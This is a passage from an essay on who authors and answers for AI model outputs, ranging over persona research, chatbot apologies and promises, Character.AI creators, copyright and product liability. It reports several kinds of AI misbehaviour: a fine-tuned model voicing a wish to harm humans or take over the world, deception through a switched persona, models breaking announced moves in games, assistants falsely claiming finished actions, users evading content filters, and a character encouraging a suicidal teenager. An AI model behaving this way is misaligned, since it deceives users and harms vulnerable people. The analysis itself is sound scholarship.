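In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model, which proposes an answer to the related question of what sort of thing produces an assistant's words. In this model, the network is like an author or an actor, and the Assistant is one of its many characters, refined by post-training. The researchers are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it sensible to discuss the Assistant's, as readers discuss Hamlet's.

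This account helps the view that the assistant is the speaker, because it gives "the assistant" a definite meaning. If it is right, the customer's "you" refers to a character with fairly stable traits that show up across many subjects. Some of the evidence for such a character comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to do one thing and find that much of its other behavior changes too.

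Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, it then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. When other researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it, the trained model didn't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what kind of character would give such an answer. Someone who slips a flaw into a program unasked may well be malicious, while someone who supplies it on request is only following instructions. They compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

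The comparison is informative because the code was the same in both cases. Still, the explanation came after the first result, and it could probably also have fit a result in which the model stayed harmless, since most programmers who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious.

A second line of evidence comes from activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked models to play various roles, and a language model judged whether each response came from an AI assistant or fully embodied the role. According to Marks and colleagues, the study found a direction in the activations with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. When the researchers pushed the activations the other way, the models seemed to forget that they were AI assistants. The same direction existed before post-training,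 when it appeared to represent human characters who resembled an assistant. This is better evidence than the coding result for the claim that post-training selects and refines a character the network could already simulate.

The third experiment makes the line between model and character harder to draw. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user announces a coin toss. The model must work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias persisted across 50 versions, which paired five tasks the model prefers with five it avoids and swapped the sides of the coin. Before post-training, the same network typically gave each side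 about 50%.

The model was completing the user's sentence here, so the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. The Assistant's preferences might affect other characters' lines. The network might also have acquired the same preferences, or it might have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues take results like this one as evidence against the view that a finished model only predicts text, but they don't think their observations settle which of these explanations is right.

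Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how much it leaves out. The possibilities range from a network that has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character appears, and they show how this could mislead a user without any character lying. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob sincerely doesn't know the results, but the user is still misled.

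The character can also disappear. When asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, some assistants eventually produced text resembling their training data. Because post-training is growing, Marks and colleagues can't say whether future assistants will fit the account as well as current ones do.

Even a complete version of the account would show only who produces the wording, which is one sense of "author". None of these experiments bears on who is responsible for the words, and the comparison with fiction gives little reason to think that either the network or the character is. Readers can't hold either a novelist or a character to a promise that the character makes.

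The account helps explain Mira's mistake. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to get it wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Mira's sentence about the 30 days looks like the second case, because the network was writing lines for a well-informed bank assistant without having the bank's loan terms. This plausibly explains the false sentence, but the customer still has to pay the fee.

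### Network, character or conversation

"Mira" could mean the network, the character or the single conversation with this customer. Ordinary users can't tell which they mean, and they seldom need to. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that when people think a passage sounds just like Claude, they are recognising a manner of responding, which doesn't identify what produced the passage. A person can parody Claude, another model can imitate it, and Claude can write in a different style when asked. Similarly, experienced listeners can hear that a new guitar solo is in David Gilmour's style without knowing whether Gilmour is playing. Loi's argument is theoretical, and he proposes blind tests of whether people can recognise Claude's manner without the familiar phrases.

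Philosophers have proposed many candidates for the thing behind an assistant's manner of speaking. Loi reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six, including the weights (the network's learned numbers), a single running instance, the character, and the larger system of tools around the model. Beckmann and Butlin consider another candidate, the stretch of a conversation during which the same model keeps the same persona. If the company switches models halfway through, that stretch ends, even though the customer sees the same name in the same window. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such candidates as preliminary.

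The network composed Mira's sentence, so anyone who equates speaking with producing words would naturally call it the speaker. But the same network may also be answering recipe questions under another company's persona. Its developer can retrain it after a complaint, which may well change its later answers. Whether retraining is a sanction or only a repair depends on whether it is bad for the network, and Butlin and Viebahn would say it isn't.

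The character does better in one respect, since customers can stop believing Mira. But the damage falls on the bank, which can rename the assistant next week and start again. Mira could also survive a change of developer if the bank kept the persona instructions and the new model followed them closely.

Only the conversation involves this particular customer, so it best fits Löhr's directed commitments. If the customer asks where the 30 days came from, the reply may withdraw the claim. But the conversation may end long before the fee appears on the statement, and it has no money to reimburse the customer.

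### Apologies and promises

Assistants apologise readily. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it gave a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to "help make things right", but the help consisted of looking the topic up again. The paper compares such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, which include accepting responsibility, having the standing to take the blame, and promising to reform and make good the harm. It finds that, by this measure, a chatbot's apology is no better than the recorded one a bank plays to callers on hold.

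Magnus and colleagues also explain why an assistant's statements can be useful when its apologies aren't. Someone can find a patch of sky by looking for Orion's belt without believing in Orion. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's answer as if it were testimony and learn something about the world, provided the answer is true. The user learns nothing further about the world by pretending that the chatbot has apologised, because an apology is about the one who makes it. A bank could give Mira the power to refund fees, and then an apology from Mira might come with real redress, but the bank would be supplying the money and deciding to allow the refunds.

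Promises are less clear-cut. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Commitments* that whether an assistant's promise is empty depends on how a company has set the assistant up. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the assistant runs only when the user writes, but an assistant with a scheduling tool can keep that promise. "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the assistant can't pass on the request. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that promises are out of place for language systems because the systems can't follow through after an interaction ends. This is too sweeping for current assistants, since one with a scheduling tool can follow through.

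To see how often assistants make such promises, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and gave them to models with different tools. They counted three kinds of failure: promising something impossible, claiming to have done something when no tool had done it, and promising something possible without using the tool needed to do it. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small models failed in 45.9% of their responses. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, although it also judged the responses, including its own. Every model sometimes made a promise and didn't use the tool it had for keeping it. Telling the small models what they couldn't do nearly halved their failures when no tool was available, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

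So an assistant can sometimes do what it said it would do, but that doesn't show it has made a commitment to anyone, since an alarm clock also goes off at the time its owner set. One sign of a real commitment would be that the promise affects what the assistant does when it would gain from breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games where players announce a move publicly and can then privately make a different one. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without indicating that they knew they were breaking a promise. This makes a model's announcement a poor guide to its next move, but it doesn't prove that models can't commit themselves, since people also break promises in games and some of the departures benefited the other players.

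Mira's "I'll always be straight with you" is easier to keep than a promised reminder because it requires no scheduler, only honest answers whenever the customer writes. But "always" is a problem, because the customer's next conversation may start without any record of this one, and by next year the bank may have moved Mira to another developer's model. The conversation can keep the promise while it lasts, and the network can keep it while the bank uses that network. The character might last longer, but only if the bank keeps it and chooses a model that can play it honestly, so only the bank can promise "always", out of everything the "I" could refer to.

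In this case Mira broke the promise in the next sentence. To be straight with the customer, it would have had to say that it didn't have the loan terms, but it gave a cancellation period instead. The customer can quote the promise back to Mira and will probably receive a fluent apology, but will have to contact the bank to get the fee back.

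## The people who write characters and prompts are authors too

Somebody at the bank wrote that Mira should be friendly and always honest with customers. That person is easy to overlook, because the bank employs them and answers for their work. Character writers are more visible on Character.AI, where members of the public write characters for others to chat with. These writers don't work for the company, so it makes sense to ask separately what they have authored and what they should answer for.

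### Creator, model and user

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, lets people create characters by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform's users, lists the form's fields. Only a name and a greeting are required. The greeting can be up to 4,096 characters long and opens each new chat, word for word unless the creator lets the model vary it. The creator can also add a 50-character tagline, a 500-character description and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters, which leaves room for a long backstory and detailed instructions on how the character should talk.

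The greeting is usually scripted, and the rest works as persona instructions. The company supplies the model that generates the later replies and the filters that block some of them. The person chatting writes the other side of the conversation.

Creators write their characters' greetings, but they can also claim authorship more broadly because they decide who is speaking, what that character wants and how it relates to the user. In television, a person who devised the characters often gets a "created by" credit on episodes that other people wrote, and Character.AI similarly shows the creator's username on a character's profile. Some creators reach a very large audience. Users had exchanged messages more than 841 million times with one character, a sorcery teacher borrowed from a Japanese manga series.

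The manga's author has a claim to that character too. Kieserman and colleagues found that 57% of a random sample of characters, and 39% of the most popular ones, featured figures from existing games, series and other fiction. A creator who borrows a well-known hero can write very little and let the model fill in the rest from what it learned about the hero in training.

The person chatting also shapes the text. Some creators leave the plot entirely to the user, and one, in a popular description, tells users to make up the situation themselves. If a user brings a shipwreck into the story, the character's next lines will probably be about it, whatever the creator had in mind. Several users on Reddit described the platform as a writing partner, and one enjoyed it because the ideas were no longer only their own.

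In a small experiment, the study's researchers made 40 copies of a character and wrote that it was 21 years old in just one field of each copy, varying the field. When they asked its age, 39 copies gave the right answer and one refused, so the model evidently received every field. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more ages they supplied, the more likely the character was to give one that appeared nowhere in the form. A creator can therefore settle a simple fact by stating it clearly, but can't be sure how the model will handle conflicting instructions, which a 32,000-character definition could easily contain.

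### Whom users hold responsible

Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions that 337,863 creators had written for 5,761,412 characters. They analysed 2,468 characters in detail: the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 chosen at random, all in English. They coded relationships and themes by hand and used a Claude model to extract simple facts such as a character's age. To learn what users thought, they also analysed 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities.

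Among the popular characters, 63% had a romantic or other intimate relationship with the user, and 22% of the descriptions involved violence or abuse. These figures describe what creators asked for. The researchers didn't collect conversations and left open whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

Reddit users disagreed about whom to blame when a character behaved badly. Some blamed the company. Others blamed the character's creator, and one attributed "trash" experiences to creators who didn't know how to use the site. Still others suspected the person chatting and asked what that person had done to make the character act that way. Two users blamed strangers because they believed the characters learned from other people's chats.

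Creators disagreed too. Some accepted the blame and took a character offline to rework it, while others warned in the greeting that they didn't fully control what came next. The researchers wanted to capture the range of opinion and didn't count how many people held each view, so we don't know which is most common. A majority view wouldn't settle the matter either, since most users can't see the definition, the model's training and the filters all at once. But the disagreement does suggest that users don't treat a creator as the only author just because the creator's name is on the profile.

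### Copyright in mixed text

In 1884 the US Supreme Court heard an argument that nobody could copyright a photograph because a machine had made it. The Court disagreed because the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and drapery, and brought out the expression he wanted. Someone who works through a machine can therefore be an author if enough of the result comes from their own choices.

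Writing a prompt doesn't meet that standard by itself, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Copyright protects how an idea is expressed but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The Office regards a prompt as ideas, with the system determining how they are expressed. As an example, it prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood the prompt requested. Gemini also determined the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the next time.

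Several law professors had told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. Others argued that a user who keeps trying until the output looks right is like a painter who keeps adding paint. The Office rejected this comparison because the user only accepts or refuses what the system offers, while the painter makes every mark. One professor compared the user to a customer who walks into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one on the wall. But the Office tied its conclusion to the technology available at the time, and said that systems that give users more control might call for a different one.

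A person's own work remains theirs when it is still perceptible in the output. On Character.AI, this would normally protect an original greeting written by the character's creator. If a reply repeated two paragraphs of backstory from the character's definition, the creator would still own those paragraphs, but not the new sentences around them.

The Office explains its view with two older cases. In one, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do wasn't an author of the program. In the other, a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail was the author of the printed result, because the printer hadn't changed the substance of his work. A creator who describes a character as "jealous, protective, secretly kind" is in the woman's position, and one who writes the character's greeting is in the man's.

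The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman point out in *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* that the court left open whether a person who makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output. Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

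Jason Allen's case raises the question that Thaler's left open. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times in the image generator Midjourney, chose a picture, retouched it in Photoshop and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the generated image, but he wanted to register the whole picture. In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office's lawyers argue that he supplied ideas and picked a favourite, and that his effort makes no difference. The court hadn't ruled as of July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

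Both cases concern pictures, whereas a creator on Character.AI writes text and receives text. More of the creator's own expression can therefore survive in the output than when a prompt produces an image. That improves the creator's chances of owning parts of a reply, though probably not all of it.

### Owning a text and answering for it

Someone who doesn't own a character's replies may still have to answer for them, since ownership and responsibility often fall to different people. A swindler who copies a begging letter out of a Victorian novel and sends it to pensioners owns none of the words but is still guilty of fraud. Conversely, because US copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, a writer's children can inherit the rights to a libellous memoir without having libelled anyone.

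Copyright and liability have different purposes. Copyright gives people control over original expression, partly so that they will produce more of it. Liability for a false or harmful statement is meant to compensate the victim and discourage more such statements. The sentence about Mira's 30 days probably has no copyright owner in the United States, but that doesn't reduce what the customer who paid the fee is owed.

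The rule about ideas widens the gap. If someone asks a model for a post accusing a neighbour of theft, the model supplies the wording, which is what counts under the Office's approach. But the accusation harms the neighbour however it is worded, and it came from the prompt. So a prompt can be too thin to give its writer a copyright and still be enough to make the writer responsible.

### Credit and blame

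*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), a comment by Porsdam Mann and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a similar mismatch outside the law. It argues that a person may deserve blame for a harmful text that a model wrote for them without deserving as much credit for an equally good one.

This makes sense because credit and blame have different requirements. We praise a writer for skill or effort that shows in the text, and a user who typed one line has shown little of either. Blame requires neither, since people can be blamed for carelessness, such as publishing a generated medical leaflet without checking the doses.

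Part of the asymmetry disappears, though, if we compare praise and blame for the same act. The careless publisher is to blame for publishing the leaflet, and a publisher who checks every dose deserves credit for checking, even if a model wrote each sentence. Neither can claim credit for the prose. The asymmetry is therefore clearest when we compare praise for *composing* a text with blame for *using* it, and people who use these systems do tend to be judged on both.

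Character creators are a harder case, because they neither compose the reply nor send it. Suppose a creator writes, "A strict diet coach who never accepts excuses." A user says they have eaten nothing all day and feel faint, and the coach tells them to skip dinner too. If the coach had instead persuaded the user, kindly and in well-chosen words, to eat something and see a doctor, few people would have praised the creator, who wrote only the eight-word description and not the reply.

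The creator doesn't necessarily deserve much blame for the bad advice. Real coaches can be strict without starving anyone, and the creator could reasonably expect the same of a commercial model. The creator deserves more blame if users complain and the coach stays online unchanged, and would deserve much more if the description had read "encourages people to fast", even though that is shorter. The length of a description limits how much credit its writer can claim, but it is a poor guide to blame, which depends on what the writer asked for and could have foreseen.

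So the asymmetry holds for creators only where there is already some fault. It doesn't justify blaming a creator for every harmful reply just because the character was their idea. Many of the violent characters in the study resemble the villains and kidnappers of popular romance novels, and a novelist does nothing wrong by inventing a villain.

### Users who can't control the model, and users who try to

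The main objection to treating creators and users as authors is that they control neither the training nor the safeguards. Kieserman and colleagues describe creators who learned by trial and error how their text affected a character, and whose characters still strayed from the plot after a lot of work. The company could also change a character without editing its description. It tightened its filters over several years, and one user complained that a favourite character, once adventurous, had become passive and forgetful. A creator whose character can be changed this way would hardly feel like its sole author.

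The researchers contrast Character.AI with fan fiction sites, which only host stories that people write. Character.AI's own model produces the text that may cause harm, and nobody can review a reply before it exists. Only the company can retrain the model or add a safeguard for every character at once. This helps explain why the wrongful-death suit *Garcia v. Character Technologies* targeted the company and not whoever had typed a persona. The company also had a far better chance than the diet coach's creator of preventing the advice to skip dinner.

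The objection is much weaker when somebody is trying to get the harmful text. Users on Reddit swapped methods for getting past the filters and congratulated those who managed it. One of them might try 20 phrasings until a character accuses a real teacher of a crime, then post the accusation as fact. That user didn't train the model and may not have written a word of the accusation, but they decided what it should allege, threw away the versions that didn't allege it, and published the one that did. Choosing among outputs may not earn a copyright, but here it is good evidence that the accusation is the user's. The user is the main author in the sense that matters to the teacher, even if the company shares the blame for a filter that was easy to get around.

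Companies have an obvious interest in describing their users this way. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements about him, Google argued that he had induced them. But persistence alone doesn't make the description accurate. If a user asks 20 times what a teacher has been accused of and the model finally invents a crime, the user has supplied the teacher's name and a leading question, but the model has supplied the crime. If the user had named the crime in the prompt, the user would have supplied that too.

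## No one is the author

A user who names a crime in a prompt has supplied the accusation in the reply, but nobody supplied the 30 days in Mira's answer. The customer, the bank and the developer all contributed something to the sentence, but none of them decided to say that cancelling was free, so the sentence may have no author. The bank might still owe the customer something, but as the maker of a product that caused harm, like a kettle that scalds someone, rather than as a speaker.

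### Words that nobody meant

The main argument for this view comes from Grice's account of what it is for a person to mean something. A driver who flashes the headlights before an icy bend means something by it, because the driver wants others to slow down and to see that this is the point of the flash. If a loose wire makes the headlights flicker, other drivers may slow down too, but nobody has told them anything. Philosophers who follow Grice think that, in the same way, nobody means anything by words unless someone intends to communicate something with them.

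Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train a chatbot to produce replies that score well as continuations of a conversation, and the score is for the wording, not for a message it should convey. A system might come to favour the word "Yes" regardless of what it goes on to affirm. The scores also reflect the average tastes of paid raters and have little to do with what the current user believes.

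The intentions of the people behind the system don't make any of them the author. When a bank sends automatic letters, the letters get their meaning from its designers, who decided in advance how the software would word each figure in a customer's account. But no designer connected Mira's "30 days" with any figure. Although the bank intended Mira to answer questions about loans, that doesn't mean it intended this customer to believe this sentence.

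Not everyone accepts that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Current assistants can work on a task for hours and change their plans when a step fails, which makes it harder to deny that they have goals. But a system could have goals without the intention Grice describes, which requires it to care how a hearer understands what it is doing.

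### The conservative view of authorship

van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, defend what they call the conservative view, on which an author is someone who engages in "normal writing". Such a person knows that they are writing and what they are writing about, the text is about something, and the words are the writer's own. Normal writers usually also address readers and hope to affect them, but these features aren't essential. A page generated by ChatGPT can be about Kant, so it has one of the four essential features. On the conservative view it lacks the others, because ChatGPT doesn't know anything about Kant, doesn't know that it is writing, and has no words of its own.

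In the second half of their argument, van Woudenberg and colleagues say that ChatGPT can't play an author's part in any of the practices that rely on the idea of authorship. We use that idea to track how reliable or persuasive a writer has been and to know whom to ask for an explanation. We also use it to decide who deserves praise or punishment, and who should receive royalties or pay for harm. Who wrote a text also affects how seriously we take it, since a declaration of war matters more from a president than from a child.

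The argument about belief is weaker than the one about responsibility. One reason they give for denying that ChatGPT has beliefs is that word probabilities already explain its output. But a neurologist might explain a novelist's typing without mentioning the plot, and we wouldn't conclude that the novel had no author. Their description of ChatGPT is also out of date, since developers now train assistants for correctness and connect them to databases and cameras. The point about responsibility has held up better, although Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, rejects the link between responsibility and authorship. A five-year-old who writes a rude note is surely its author, even if we wouldn't hold the child responsible for it.

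On the conservative view, a text without an author can acquire one. If a snail leaves a trail in the sand that looks like "I love you", the trail isn't a declaration of love, but it becomes one if your partner signs it. An employee who reads a generated reply and sends it under their own name does something similar. The bank, by contrast, put its name on Mira's chat window before there was any reply to read.

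van Woudenberg and colleagues conclude that nobody owes compensation for a generated text as its author, not even the developer. They add, however, that people who make a text possible have responsibilities of their own, as a publisher does.

### Playing along

If generated text has no author, we need to explain why so many people treat it as an answer to their questions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. Mallory draws on the argument from intentions and two others. One is that a chatbot's words lack the right causal connection to the things they seem to name. The other is that a chatbot can't follow a convention, because it can't do otherwise. But people clearly learn things from chatbots, and Mallory doesn't want to call them all deluded. On Mallory's account, they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text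 is a prop and the chatbot is a character who speaks.

An object can serve as a prop even if it wasn't made to be one. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana. Make-believe can also be about real things. Someone told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot briefly pretends that Italy is a boot, and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way. We "ask" for a sum and the calculator "answers", and we can rely on the result because the marks on the screen match what correct arithmetic would give.

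Mallory applies this to a well-known story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had really believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and she didn't want a colleague watching.

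This describes much ordinary use, probably including the customer's conversation with Mira. The customer may be pretending that somebody is there, but is serious about the fee. Whether the customer learns anything true from the game depends on how well the prop matches the bank's loan terms, which only the bank could ensure. The account also assumes that users know they are pretending. Mallory accepts that some don't, and a company can make this mistake more likely by building a character that insists it is human.

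### Meaning without a speaker

Stone and Stojnić see no need for the pretence. They agree that chatbots may well lack communicative intentions, but argue that their sentences still have their ordinary meanings, partly because we couldn't properly criticise chatbots otherwise. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it had read every word, and it quoted lines she hadn't written. To call these claims false, we have to take them as claims about her essays. Mallory could reply that they are false within the game, so this argument isn't conclusive.

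They argue mainly from human mistakes, in which the words mean something that the speaker or writer didn't. Suppose someone in a quiz means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats". The answer is false and loses the point, even if everyone can see what happened. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

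A follower of Grice can object that the doctor and the contestant were at least trying to say something, while a chatbot may not be. Stone and Stojnić answer that, in people, an automatic process selects words from a mental store and sometimes selects the wrong one. A word's identity comes from its history, which runs back through other speakers to whoever coined it. A language model also selects its words from a store, which it acquired from human text. A wave that happens to leave the letters of "Spain" in the sand has no such connection with the word. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess.

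They also have to explain words whose reference depends on context, such as "the loan" in Mira's answer. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention settles what such words refer to. Stone and Stojnić reply with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to think the speaker has called Reagan "her" by mistake, although taking the word to refer to Thatcher would make much more sense. Stone and Stojnić infer that rules of language, not guesses about intentions, settle the reference. Their argument is about pronouns in certain constructions and may not extend to every case, but "the loan" is an easy case because the customer had just mentioned it.

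Meaning without a speaker is therefore a coherent idea, and lawyers are used to something like it. If a firm copies a clause from an old template and neither side reads it before signing, a court can still interpret the clause by the ordinary meaning of its words. Mira's sentence can likewise have a meaning in English, and be false about this customer's loan, even if nobody meant anything by it.

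### The assistant as a product

The legal counterpart of the no-author view treats an assistant as a thing that somebody made. Most legal systems distinguish between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which don't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects. When an object does harm, courts normally look for a person or company connected with it to hold responsible, such as a dog's owner. For manufactured goods, they often use product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

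Megan Garcia brought such a claim over a chatbot in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their request in May 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). A judge deciding such a request has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the facts that follow are Garcia's account and not a court's findings.

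Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team, and the therapist his parents took him to didn't know about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and, in his last messages, told the character that he would come home to it. The character's replies encouraged him.

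Garcia complained about what the characters had written and how the company had designed the app. The app didn't check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Its characters stammered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that even user-created characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

Garcia's complaint also quoted a warning from Google employees about an earlier chatbot. They feared that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text", because people naturally assume that words express the intentions of somebody accountable for them. This is close to the argument that generated text has no author, and she used it against the companies. If the words have no author, an app that leads a child to feel that they do may be badly designed.

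### What the judge decided

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all of Garcia's claims, because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, and noted that the chatbot had none of its own. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which are protected, but she found that it hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech.

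*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. The lack of an author doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects generated text. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, notes that the test in American law is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker. Readers can have an interest in receiving a text that nobody meant, so generated text might eventually get protection even if the no-author view is right.

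Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. When a mother sued over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son, the court rejected the claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Conway similarly allowed product claims about defects in the Character.AI app, but not about the ideas or expressions within it.

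The line between a character's design and its text will often be hard to draw. A missing age check is plainly part of the design, but a stammer is part of both, and training that makes a character affectionate affects almost everything it writes.

The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including those for negligence and failure to warn. Google also had to stay in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product. Conway didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

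The case ended before anyone answered those questions. In January 2026 the court dismissed it after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal found no settlement terms in the court documents. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The May 2025 order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts are free to reject.

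### Software under European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An assistant launched earlier can come under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, changes it substantially.

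An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the claimant has shown to be likely. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss.

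The directive's preamble adds that information isn't a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's bad medical advice is more like that article or more like a false reading from a glucose meter. The meter seems the better comparison when the same fault in the software keeps producing dangerous answers, but companies can cite the preamble to argue that the advice is more like the article.

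### Injuries, reputations and fees

A company can be liable for harm even if no one is the author of the words that caused it. A kettle's manufacturer has to pay if a faulty lid scalds someone, although no one has said anything. This gives a way out of Löhr's dilemma, which is that either chatbots don't really speak or they must bear some responsibility themselves. Even if the diet coach on Character.AI didn't tell anyone anything, a user who collapsed after following its advice could argue that the company should have designed it to respond differently to someone who feels faint. The claim against Google suggests that product law may also apply to the developer of a model inside another company's assistant, even though the developer isn't the speaker.

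The approach works much less well for a false statement about somebody else. Suppose Mira tells a customer that a local builder has a conviction for fraud, and the builder loses the job. The builder has never used Mira and has no physical injury. All the harm comes from the sentence's meaning, which Conway excluded from the product claims she allowed, and the European directive doesn't compensate for lost income of this kind. The builder will also want somebody to withdraw the accusation, which product liability doesn't require. Defamation law covers such harm, but applying it means deciding who published the statement.

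Mira's false sentence about the loan is closer to the builder's case than to the kettle's. The design fault is easy to find, because the bank set Mira up to answer questions about fees without giving it the loan terms. But the customer has lost only money. The European directive doesn't cover that, and American courts generally reject product claims for purely financial loss. The customer would need a claim like the negligent misrepresentation that Moffatt proved against Air Canada. That requires the sentence to be false in its ordinary meaning and the bank to have been careless, but it doesn't require anyone at the bank to have meant the sentence.

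## Can the written part be told apart from the learned part?

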